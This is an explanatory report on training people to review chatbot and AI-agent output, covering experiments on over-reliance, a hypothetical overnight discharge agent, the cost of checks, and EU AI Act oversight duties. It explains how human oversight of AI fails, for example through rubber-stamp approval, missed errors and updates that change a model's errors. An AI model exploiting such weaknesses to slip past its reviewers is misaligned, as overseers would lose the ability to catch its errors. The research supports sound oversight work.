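Consultants who had the lesson finished almost five minutes sooner than those who had only GPT-4, a statistically significant difference. The times alone don't show why. The consultants may have got a finished-looking answer faster and spent less time with the interviews, or they may have been more efficient in general and made more mistakes for some other reason.

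Consultants who had used GPT-4 also wrote more persuasive recommendations. The graders, who did not know the correct answer, gave these recommendations higher marks for coherence, including those that picked the wrong brand. A manager who checks work done with a chatbot therefore can't treat a good argument as a sign that the conclusion is right.

The remaining consultants developed and marketed a new shoe, a set of tasks GPT-4 handled well. Graders scored their work at 4.38 out of 10 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with both GPT-4 and the lesson. The difference between the last two scores was small but statistically significant. A lesson that only made people rely on the chatbot more, shifting their criterion towards acceptance, would produce this pattern of better work on tasks the chatbot does well and worse work on tasks it does badly.

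It remains a guess, because different people did the two kinds of task and graders measured success differently on each. The brand case was also a single problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, so nobody can calculate how often the same consultants would have rejected good advice. Newer models may well solve that case, but people still have to work out which tasks a chatbot is bad at, and the answer changes with each new model.

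### A short text and a two-hour workshop

In two school studies, researchers tried to teach people how chatbots fail. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The longer text explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of a text, described its limits and risks, and gave tips for using it, with screenshots of real mistakes. The control text only introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

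The 36 pupils in the analysis then saw eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four right and four wrong. ChatGPT had really given all of these solutions, and the wrong ones looked plausible at first. In one, for example, ChatGPT assigned a child an age that wasn't on the list of possible ages. For each puzzle, pupils could use the solution, or reject it and choose from four other answers. They had no time limit.

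| | Control text | Text on how ChatGPT works and fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 17 | 19 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d' | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The decrease in accepted wrong solutions was not statistically significant. Puppart and Aru report a p-value of .236, which fits a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about .47. The increase in rejected right solutions was significant (p = .025). Out of 100 wrong and 100 right solutions, pupils who read the text would accept about seven fewer wrong ones and reject about 18 more right ones.

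The d' values in the table come from these group averages. Pupils who read the control text rejected 44.1% of wrong solutions and 19.1% of right ones, so

d' = z(0.441) − z(0.191) = −0.15 + 0.87, or about 0.73 before rounding

The same calculation gives about 0.37 for the other group. The text apparently made pupils more willing to reject any solution and, if anything, worse at choosing which to reject. But the drop in d' is only roughly one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. A d' calculated from group averages also differs somewhat from the average of the pupils' own d' values, which would be very imprecise because each pupil had only four right and four wrong solutions. There is no sign that the text made pupils better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

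Even the extra rejections may not have come from suspicion, because pupils who answered "no" got to solve the puzzle themselves, and some may have wanted to. Pupils who took longer to decide tended to accept fewer wrong solutions but reject more right ones, which fits either explanation. The longer text did not make pupils take longer to decide.

Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who had read the longer text in under 30 seconds. This removed hasty readers from only one group, which should have made the text look more effective than it was, but the text still brought no clear benefit.

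A warning can't make up for a reviewer's inability to do the task. Pupils who rejected a wrong solution seldom went on to choose the right one. Across both groups, they rejected wrong solutions 69 times and then chose the correct answer in 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among the four remaining answers would have given 25%.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru mention two that reduced over-reliance in experiments, a warning that a model does worse on unfamiliar data (Chiang and Yin) and a five-minute text (Morrill and Noetel). A specific warning could help more than general facts about ChatGPT because it tells people when to be careful, although none of these experiments compared the two directly.

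Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026) tested a longer lesson that included practice on 116 pupils in grades 8 and 9 at a French school. In a two-hour workshop, some pupils learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. They discussed faults in chatbot answers, then worked in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked another question if necessary. The exercises covered different subjects from the later test.

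Two days later, these pupils and a control group that had not attended the workshop each solved six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, they saw a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace. Three prompts were good and three were vague, leaving out information the chatbot needed. After reading the chatbot's answer, pupils judged whether it was correct. They could ask follow-up questions before writing their own final answer.

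| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 40 | 76 |
| Vague prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| d' for telling vague prompts from good ones | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Final answers (out of 20) | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The clearest difference was in follow-up questions. Pupils who had attended the workshop were about twice as likely to ask another question when a vague prompt had produced a weak answer. They may have noticed the weakness more often, or they may have got into the habit of asking again whatever the answer. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know how often they followed up good answers.

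Even an indiscriminate habit would do less harm here than in the Estonian study, where pupils who rejected a right solution lost it. A needless follow-up question takes a few seconds, and the pupil still has the good answer. Reviewers can therefore benefit from such a quick check even if they aren't very good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The difference in d' was not significant (p = .150), and it concerns prompts rather than answers. The pupils' judgments of the answers are more relevant to oversight, and the workshop appears to have improved them. Both groups judged answers to good prompts differently from answers to vague ones, but the difference was significantly larger in the workshop group (p = .012). Greater suspicion of every answer would not by itself produce this result, because it would lower confidence in good and weak answers alike. This is the best evidence in these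 studies that a general course can help people tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones.

The workshop may also have taught pupils what to do after they reject something. When control pupils replaced a good prompt with their own, their final answers tended to get worse, which did not happen in the workshop group. Among pupils who had accepted vague prompts, those who asked follow-up questions tended to give better final answers, by about five points out of 20, but only in the workshop group. However, pupils chose whether to ask, so more able pupils may have both asked more questions and given better answers.

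The comparison has several weaknesses. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and did not measure science ability beforehand. Their main analyses account for each pupil answering several questions, but not for pupils in the same class sharing teachers and friends, so the p-values may be too low. Also, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. If they were weaker or less interested than their classmates, their absence would inflate the workshop group's results. The control group had no substitute lesson, so some of the gain could have come from two extra hours with a chatbot.

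The French result looks much more encouraging than the Estonian one. Practice could be the reason, as it seems to have been for the students in Berlin who experienced the aid's failures in AutoCAMS. But the French pupils' lesson was also about 28 times as long as that of the Estonian pupils who read the longer text. The French pupils were younger, did different tasks, and could ask the chatbot questions, while the Estonians only saw screenshots. A trainer can reasonably prefer a workshop to a leaflet on this evidence, but it doesn't show that two hours of lectures would work as well.

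*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (2026), a planned experiment that entered a trial registry in August 2026, may help with the question of practice. It will randomise whole groups of learners and study "fading" support, in which learners get less and less help with the steps of evaluating advice. It will also examine whether they revise their judgments and whether the skill transfers.

### Arguments for both answers

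Reviewers may find a chatbot's reasons convincing because they only see one side of the argument. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether showing people both sides helps. They asked 192 people four questions with two possible answers each, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to answer alone, and were right only 55% of the time before they consulted a language model.

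Half of the participants then read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer. Afterwards, all participants questioned the model freely before giving a final answer. Recchia and colleagues had told them that the model was right most of the time, but not always. The model had correctly answered exactly three of each participant's four questions when asked directly beforehand.

| | No arguments | Arguments for both answers | Model alone |
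|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 | |

The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but on the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read the arguments were significantly more accurate than people who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation in a new experiment.

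It is also unclear whether the arguments helped people recognise wrong answers or just made them less willing to follow the model. People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general. If the arguments had helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, they should have widened the gap between how far people moved towards each. Recchia and colleagues predicted this but found no significant effect. A general reluctance to follow the model would also increase accuracy when it is wrong, so the result may be another shift in the criterion.

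The arguments seem to have made people's stated probabilities less accurate. The Brier score, which measures how far these probabilities were from what turned out to be true, was significantly higher in the group that read both arguments. A right answer counts the same whether the person was 60% or 95% sure of it, but a doctor deciding whether to order another test needs to know how sure she should be. A method that adds a few correct answers but makes her confidence less accurate could leave her worse off.

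Reading two arguments is an aid during the task, not training, but everyone in the experiment also completed a tutorial, which took a median of 18 minutes and recommended ways of questioning the model. For example, participants could ask for specific facts before asking for the answer, or present each answer as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. After the tutorial, they were right 71% of the time overall, less often than if they had always accepted the model's answer.

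The tactics did work for some people. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which somebody gave the right answer even though the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of them, the person had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer this time. The rest were mostly luck, slips or prior knowledge. So some people can use these tactics successfully, but an 18-minute tutorial isn't enough to teach most people to do so. Everyone in the experiment received the tutorial, so it can't show how much the tutorial helped.

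In a second study, participants checked long GPT-4 answers online, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Requiring reviewers to look things up may therefore make them more confident in wrong answers.

### Whether reviewers know how a chatbot has affected them

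If reviewers could tell when a chatbot had misled them, a supervisor could ask them to flag doubtful cases. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied this in 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. They also rated how much the chatbot had influenced them.

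The rankings of 65 students became more accurate, those of 26 became less accurate, and those of the other 94 stayed equally accurate. The chatbot evidently helped on average, but it made the rankings worse for more than a quarter of the students whose accuracy changed. Because all the students had heard the lecture, it is unclear whether the lecture reduced the number whose rankings got worse.

Students who had done poorly before using the chatbot improved the most. They had the most to learn from it, but their results also had the most room to rise and the least room to fall. Some had probably been unlucky on their first attempt and would have done better on a second one without any help.

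Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose performance didn't change. Hayden and colleagues take this to suggest that students couldn't reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for that, because a student who changed her ranking on the chatbot's advice was right to call it influential, even if the advice was bad. Asking students whether the chatbot had brought them closer to the right diagnosis would have been a better test.

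Other findings give reason to doubt people's self-assessments. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people with AI help overestimated their performance on a task by four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. This was a correlation, so it doesn't show that courses cause overconfidence. Similarly, the Estonian pupils who had read the longer text said they knew more about using ChatGPT wisely, but then rejected nearly twice as many of its correct solutions. In France, pupils' opinions of chatbots and of their own thinking habits did not predict how well they did.

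Hayden and colleagues suggest following the lecture and practice case with a teacher-led discussion. Unlike a closing questionnaire, this would give the 26 students whose rankings got worse a chance to find out that the chatbot had misled them and to see which of its claims they should have checked.

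## Whether findings about decision aids hold for reviewers of AI output

Much of the best evidence on training comes from students who diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft, drivers with cruise control and auditors with a formula. A hospital that wants its doctors to review the work of chatbots would like to rely on these results. The argument for doing so is that the jobs are alike in the ways that matter, because in each a person receives output that is usually right and has to notice when it is wrong. It depends on five premises:

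1. The errors people meet in training resemble those they will meet at work.
2. The reviewer has evidence about the case that doesn't come from the system.
3. Checking the output costs less than doing the work again.
4. The reviewer learns afterwards who was right.
5. The people in the experiments resemble the people who do the job.

How well these findings hold depends on what the person is reviewing. In AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulation, a short diagnosis appeared next to gauges that students could open and read. Our doctor might instead ask a chatbot to summarise a patient's 60-page file and suggest a diagnosis, and get back two pages of prose. Or the hospital might use an AI agent, a system that takes many actions on its own to complete a task, to arrange a ward's discharges overnight. In the morning the doctor would have to approve a record of 200 actions, such as cancelling prescriptions,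 booking appointments and writing letters.

### Whether the errors are alike

According to Edward Thorndike's old principle of identical elements, training in one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, to a task much like the one practised, from far transfer, to a task that differs in subject, setting or purpose. Going from dealing with a leaking valve on a spacecraft to checking a chatbot's account of a patient is far transfer on almost any measure. But Thorndike's principle is hard to apply, because somebody has to decide which elements count.

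General resemblance may be a poor guide. Szalma (1997), a master's thesis on vigilance, examined how training with feedback affected performance on several monitoring tasks. Two kinds of task that were alike in their general structure, but required different kinds of judgment, gave dramatically different results. Feedback changed how readily people reported a signal when they had to compare things, but not when they had to make an absolute judgment. A doctor who checks a summary against the patient's file is comparing two texts, while a doctor who asks herself whether a diagnosis sounds right is judging it against what she remembers. Training in one might do little for the other, even with the same chatbot on the same screen. (Vigilance tasks use much simpler signals than medical prose, so this is only a suggestion.)

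The AutoCAMS aid could fail in two ways, by missing a fault or by giving a wrong diagnosis, and practice with missed faults did not make students check diagnoses more thoroughly. A chatbot's summary can fail in more ways. It can leave out an allergy, swap two dates, invent a test result, or draw a bad conclusion from correct facts. An agent can also make mistakes that no single entry in its record reveals. Suppose it finds two prescriptions for the same blood thinner and cancels one as a duplicate. An hour later, working from an out-of-date list, it cancels the other as a duplicate. Each entry looks sensible, but the patient now has no blood thinner. A doctor who has practised only on single wrong recommendations may not think to look for such pairs.

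A trainer can make the first premise truer by having reviewers practice on errors that the chatbot or agent has made on the hospital's own cases. The practice errors will overlap with the ones reviewers meet in their work only as long as the system keeps making the same errors.

### When an update changes the errors

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, hired crowd workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled 150 objects as defective or not. Workers could accept a label, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. The true labels were random, so nobody could get better at the task itself. But Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square, and workers could learn the rule because they saw the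 result after each object.

Bansal and colleagues used a decision aid called Marvin that was right 80% of the time at first, and raised its accuracy to 85% after 75 objects. In one group, the rule for its errors stayed the same. In another, Marvin made errors on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares. In a third, Marvin made errors on objects it used to get right, and these workers did worse than workers whose Marvin had not improved. Updates that introduced no new errors raised workers' performance.

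The payoffs explain how a better system can lead to worse results. Suppose a worker has learned the old rule perfectly and keeps following it. Suppose also the worst case, in which all of Marvin's errors after the update are on objects where she used to trust it.

| Situation | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|
| Before the update, following the rule | $3.20 |
| After an update with no new errors, following the old rule | $3.20 |
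| After an update with only new errors, following the old rule | $0.20 |
| After either update, accepting every label | $1.00 |
| After either update, having learned the new rule | $3.40 |

In the worst case, a worker who knew the old Marvin well would earn less than one who accepted everything. The workers in the game could at least relearn the rule from the results they saw, whereas our doctor may not know that the chatbot has changed.

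To measure how much of a user's experience survives an update, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

The score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right, so a score of 1 means the new model makes no new errors. Researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, giving the first model 200 examples and the second 5,000. The second was always better overall, but the scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest was for one type of model that predicted deaths, where the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Smaller updates may cause fewer new errors, since most of the data here was added in a single step.

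Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors when they train the new version. Up to a point, this preserved more of the old model's successes without significantly reducing accuracy, but beyond that point accuracy fell. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

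These are simple models with one right answer per case, but a hospital could apply the same idea to a chatbot. It could run the same few hundred test files before and after each update, then tell its doctors which kinds of file the old version got right but the new one gets wrong. That list would be more useful to them than being told that the chatbot is now better on average.

### Whether the reviewer has independent evidence

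The gauges in AutoCAMS were always right and did not depend on the aid, so a student who read them properly could settle any doubt. Our doctor can do something similar when she reviews a summary, by opening the patient's file. Reading the chatbot's reasons is no substitute, because if it misread a potassium level of 3.1 as 8.1, its explanation of why the patient needs urgent treatment will probably rest on the 8.1. If she asked a general question, such as whether two drugs are safe together, there is no file to open, and she has to rely on her own knowledge or look it up.

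With an agent, the software's record of each action is independent of the agent's own account. The record may show that the agent cancelled a prescription at 3:10, but to judge whether that was right, the doctor has to know what the patient's chart looked like then. Because the agent has been changing the charts all night, part of that evidence is lost unless the hospital saves earlier versions.

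Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, use a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that separates overseers who form their own judgment from those whose judgment depends partly on how the system presents the case. They say an overseer can assess a system effectively only if she can judge at least partly without it. A doctor who has read only the chatbot's summary can't do that, however good her training. A hospital can have her look at the patient or the file first, although that takes time. Having the evidence available isn't enough either, since many of the consultants who chose the wrong brand with GPT-4's help had the interviews that pointed to the right one.

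### What a check costs, and the shortcuts it encourages

An AutoCAMS student could check a diagnosis by opening a handful of readings. Checking a chatbot can take nearly as long as doing the work. Let T be the time the work takes by hand, g the time it takes to use the system, and k the time a proper check takes. Then

time saved = T − g − k

Suppose our doctor needs 60 minutes to read the file and reach a diagnosis by herself. The chatbot takes 2 minutes to produce a summary, which contains 40 claims that she can check against the file. If each check takes one minute, she saves 18 minutes. If each takes a minute and a half, she spends 2 minutes more than she would have without the chatbot.

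The agent's record is harder to check. If each of its 200 actions has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. A reviewer who checks 20 randomly chosen actions perfectly has a 10% chance of finding any particular error. An operator who learned on AutoCAMS to check everything relevant before accepting a diagnosis can't do that for all 200 actions.

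Some checks take much less effort than the work, though. A search for every patient who had a blood thinner at midnight and none at six would catch the double cancellation without anybody reading the record. A programmer can run tests on code that took hours to write. The premise is more likely to hold if training teaches reviewers to use such checks instead of reading every step.

When proper checks take a lot of effort, reviewers have a reason to take shortcuts, some of which resemble gaming. Our doctor, convinced that a patient has sepsis, could ask the chatbot to "confirm sepsis" instead of asking what is wrong. She could also repeat a question until she gets the answer she wants. If the chatbot gives that answer one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, she has a 65% chance of getting it within ten attempts and about a 90% chance within 22. If she saves only the last answer,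 the file will contain the diagnosis she wanted and none of the earlier answers.

Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly can also be good practice. A doctor who decides beforehand to ask five times and writes down all five answers learns how consistent they are. She is gaming the process if she stops when she likes an answer and discards the rest.

The measured rates of gaming come from older systems, so they can't be used to estimate how often people re-run chatbots. The aid that Farewell's auditors used, for example, always gave the same answer to the same inputs, so they couldn't have changed its answer by re-running it. Recchia and colleagues recorded conversations in which a model that had earlier been wrong gave the right answer when a participant asked. Repeated questions can therefore change an answer, but those participants wanted the truth rather than a particular result.

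The other shortcut is to approve without reading. This leaves a record as misleading as gaming does, though it isn't gaming as defined here because the reviewer doesn't touch the inputs. Faas and colleagues argue that a person who has to approve every output, and does so as a matter of routine, provides no oversight. Their argument is about what counts as oversight, not how many reviewers behave this way. An employer could use approval times to get a minimum count of these reviewers, since nobody reads two pages in five seconds. To find out whether the slower reviewers were reading, it would have to plant errors and see who approved them.

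### Whether the reviewer learns who was right

People learned most from experience in the experiments where they soon found out about their mistakes. The alarm light in AutoCAMS stayed red after a wrong repair, and the workers with Marvin saw their earnings change after every object. Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually gets no such feedback. Someone overseeing an agent finds out quickly about some mistakes but not others. The doctor will hear quickly about an appointment booked at a closed clinic, but a patient left without a blood thinner may have a stroke weeks later and be treated at another hospital.

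The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues worked without such feedback for most of three months. Eight tutors of a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant as part of their regular job. Each had to comment on at least five conversations a week, which would have covered about a quarter of all conversations if every student had one a week. The tutors' comments changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer first wanted to check how good the comments were.

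The tutors disliked how repetitive the work was and that they couldn't see what effect their comments had. Faas and colleagues then changed the software so that tutors could filter conversations and share them with each other. This made the work more stimulating and less lonely, but the tutors still did not know whether their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens can't solve this, because the tutors' comments weren't connected to what the assistant did next.

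The study covered eight tutors in one course and didn't count the errors they caught, so it can't show that missing feedback makes people worse at reviewing. It does show a real reviewing job in which the fourth premise largely failed. A tutor who wants to improve needs to know whether her comment had an effect and, more basically, whether it was correct. An employer could tell reviewers whether they were correct by having an expert check a sample of their decisions, or by slipping in cases with known answers.

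### Who the participants were, and whether doing a job prepares people to review it

Most of the experiments used students or crowd workers, and the game with Marvin was designed so that no participant could have expertise. The reviewers a hospital wants to train have diagnosed patients for years without a chatbot, so they may notice errors that a student would miss. However, the trained physicians who received flawed advice from ChatGPT still did worse than colleagues who received sound advice.

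Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, examined whether experience of doing a job by hand carries over to watching a machine do it. Their earlier NASA report, *The Internal Model*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighteen male students took part on six days. Some used a control stick to make a cursor follow a moving target, while others watched an autopilot do it. About five times in each two-and-a-half-minute trial, the cursor began to respond differently to the controls, and the student had to press a trigger when he noticed the change. After each trial, all the students heard how well they had done.

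Students who steered noticed the changes faster and more accurately than students who watched. After three days, two of the groups swapped tasks.

| First three days | Last three days | Detection in the last three days |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Watching | Better than that of people watching for the first time |
| Watching | Steering | A small advantage on the first test day that had gone by the next; no reliable difference overall |
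| Watching | Watching | No reliable improvement on people watching for the first time |

People got better at watching after three days of steering, but not after three days of watching with feedback. Those who had steered could no longer feel the stick when they were watching, so their improvement must have come from something else. Kessel and Wickens think it came from an internal model, or a sense of how the system normally behaves.

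Each group had only six people, and the statistical test compared people who had previously steered with people watching for the first time, rather than with those who had already watched for three days. Not every study has found the experiment's first result, that steering makes changes easier to notice. A review from MITRE, an American research organisation, describes work by Ephrath and Curry that pointed to an advantage for automatic control, but notes that Kessel and Wickens consistently found the opposite.

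Controlling a cursor is also very different from reviewing a medical file. But if the result holds for doctors, those who learned to diagnose by themselves will review a chatbot's diagnoses better than those who learned by approving them. The fifth premise could then be wrong in both directions, because the experiments may underestimate today's reviewers, who have done the work by hand, and overestimate their replacements in ten years.

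### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act relies on training in three places. Article 4 applies to AI systems in general. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. The Act calls the organisation that supplies a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, so in our example the hospital is a deployer. (The Act's own term "operator" means such organisations, not the person at the screen.)

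| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that people can oversee effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

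Article 4 of the AI Act used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this duty is now weaker. Organisations must take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

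The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. Organisations had reported that a strict duty did not suit all of them, and data indicated that it added to the burden of compliance, particularly for smaller companies. Neither reason shows whether the training worked. The Act also defines AI literacy broadly, to include making informed use of AI and being aware of its opportunities and risks. A member of staff could do both without being able to spot a wrong answer.

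The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closer to describing a reviewer's job. It requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand their capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret output correctly, override or stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. This last requirement is weak, since students in Skitka's study who had a lesson on the bias still followed 43% of wrong directives.

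At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people from a distance, such as by their faces, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. Working in pairs did not help the students in Skitka's study, but they sat together. Two people who check separately may do better, as long as the second doesn't know what the first decided.

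Article 26 makes deployers responsible for choosing suitable overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* is firmer than the new Article 4 because it requires overseers to have the necessary competence, not just receive support in developing it. The July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* keeps this requirement in the article's second paragraph. But the article does not define "necessary" or mention a test. A hospital might point to a 20-hour course like the one the physicians in Pakistan took, but the trial does not show that such a course is enough.

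ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* set out the new dates. The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Some large public IT systems have longer. Under the rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, AI components of these that go into service before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030. Until December 2027, the softened Article 4 is therefore the only one of the three duties that applies.

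The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* instead criticizes the Act for concentrating on providers and not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A chatbot's maker can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but it can't give our doctor a quieter ward or the extra 40 minutes she needs to check the summary.

### The case for and against each kind of training

Decision theory is the most likely to carry over, because its rules don't depend on any particular system. Fong and colleagues found that people could apply a statistical rule to subjects they had not practised on, and the formula for using a chatbot's error rate stays the same when an update changes that rate. Decision theory could be especially useful when a doctor has to choose which entries in an agent's record to check. Suppose a cancelled prescription has a 1% chance of being wrong and a mistake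 costs $5,000, while a letter has a 2% chance of being wrong and a mistake costs $10. The expected loss is $50 for each cancellation and $0.20 for each letter, so she should check the cancellations first, even though the letters are more likely to be wrong.

However, error rates are harder to find for a chatbot than for an older aid. A sepsis alert has one error rate on a given ward, whereas a chatbot may be right about 98% of common infections and 60% of rare drug interactions, and nobody has measured its accuracy on most of the questions a doctor might ask. People also gave too little weight to costs in the factory experiments of Botzer and colleagues, even though they had been told exactly what the costs were. Even an operator who weighs these factors correctly still needs some sign that a particular answer is wrong.

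The case for system instruction rests on limits set by what information a system can access. A chatbot can't take account of blood results that nobody gave it, and an agent that works only with records can't notice that a patient looks grey. These limits remain after an update unless somebody connects the system to new information. A doctor can also use them to work out what to do, as Kieras and Bovair require of useful knowledge about a device.

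A list of topics on which a chatbot does badly is more like the rule about Marvin's blue squares, and after an update it could be worse than no list. A general account of how language models work stays accurate for longer, but the Estonian pupils who read one were no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. An employer could reasonably teach the limits of access once and date the rest of the training material.

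Trainers can easily arrange for reviewers to learn by use. For example, they can plant errors in real summaries, let doctors practise on them, and immediately tell them what they missed. Results from the French workshop suggest that practice with a chatbot can carry over to questions on other subjects, at least for two days. But the Berlin students mostly learned to look for the kind of failure they had encountered, and chatbots and agents fail in more ways than a trainer can stage. Most reviewers also stop getting the feedback that made the practice effective once it ends.

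Kessel and Wickens's result suggests that reviewers could practice by doing the work without the system. This kind of practice needs no planted errors, and no update makes it obsolete. Our doctor could diagnose every tenth patient before opening the chatbot's summary. She would lose the hour that the chatbot was supposed to save on each of these cases, so a busy hospital is likely to drop this practice first.
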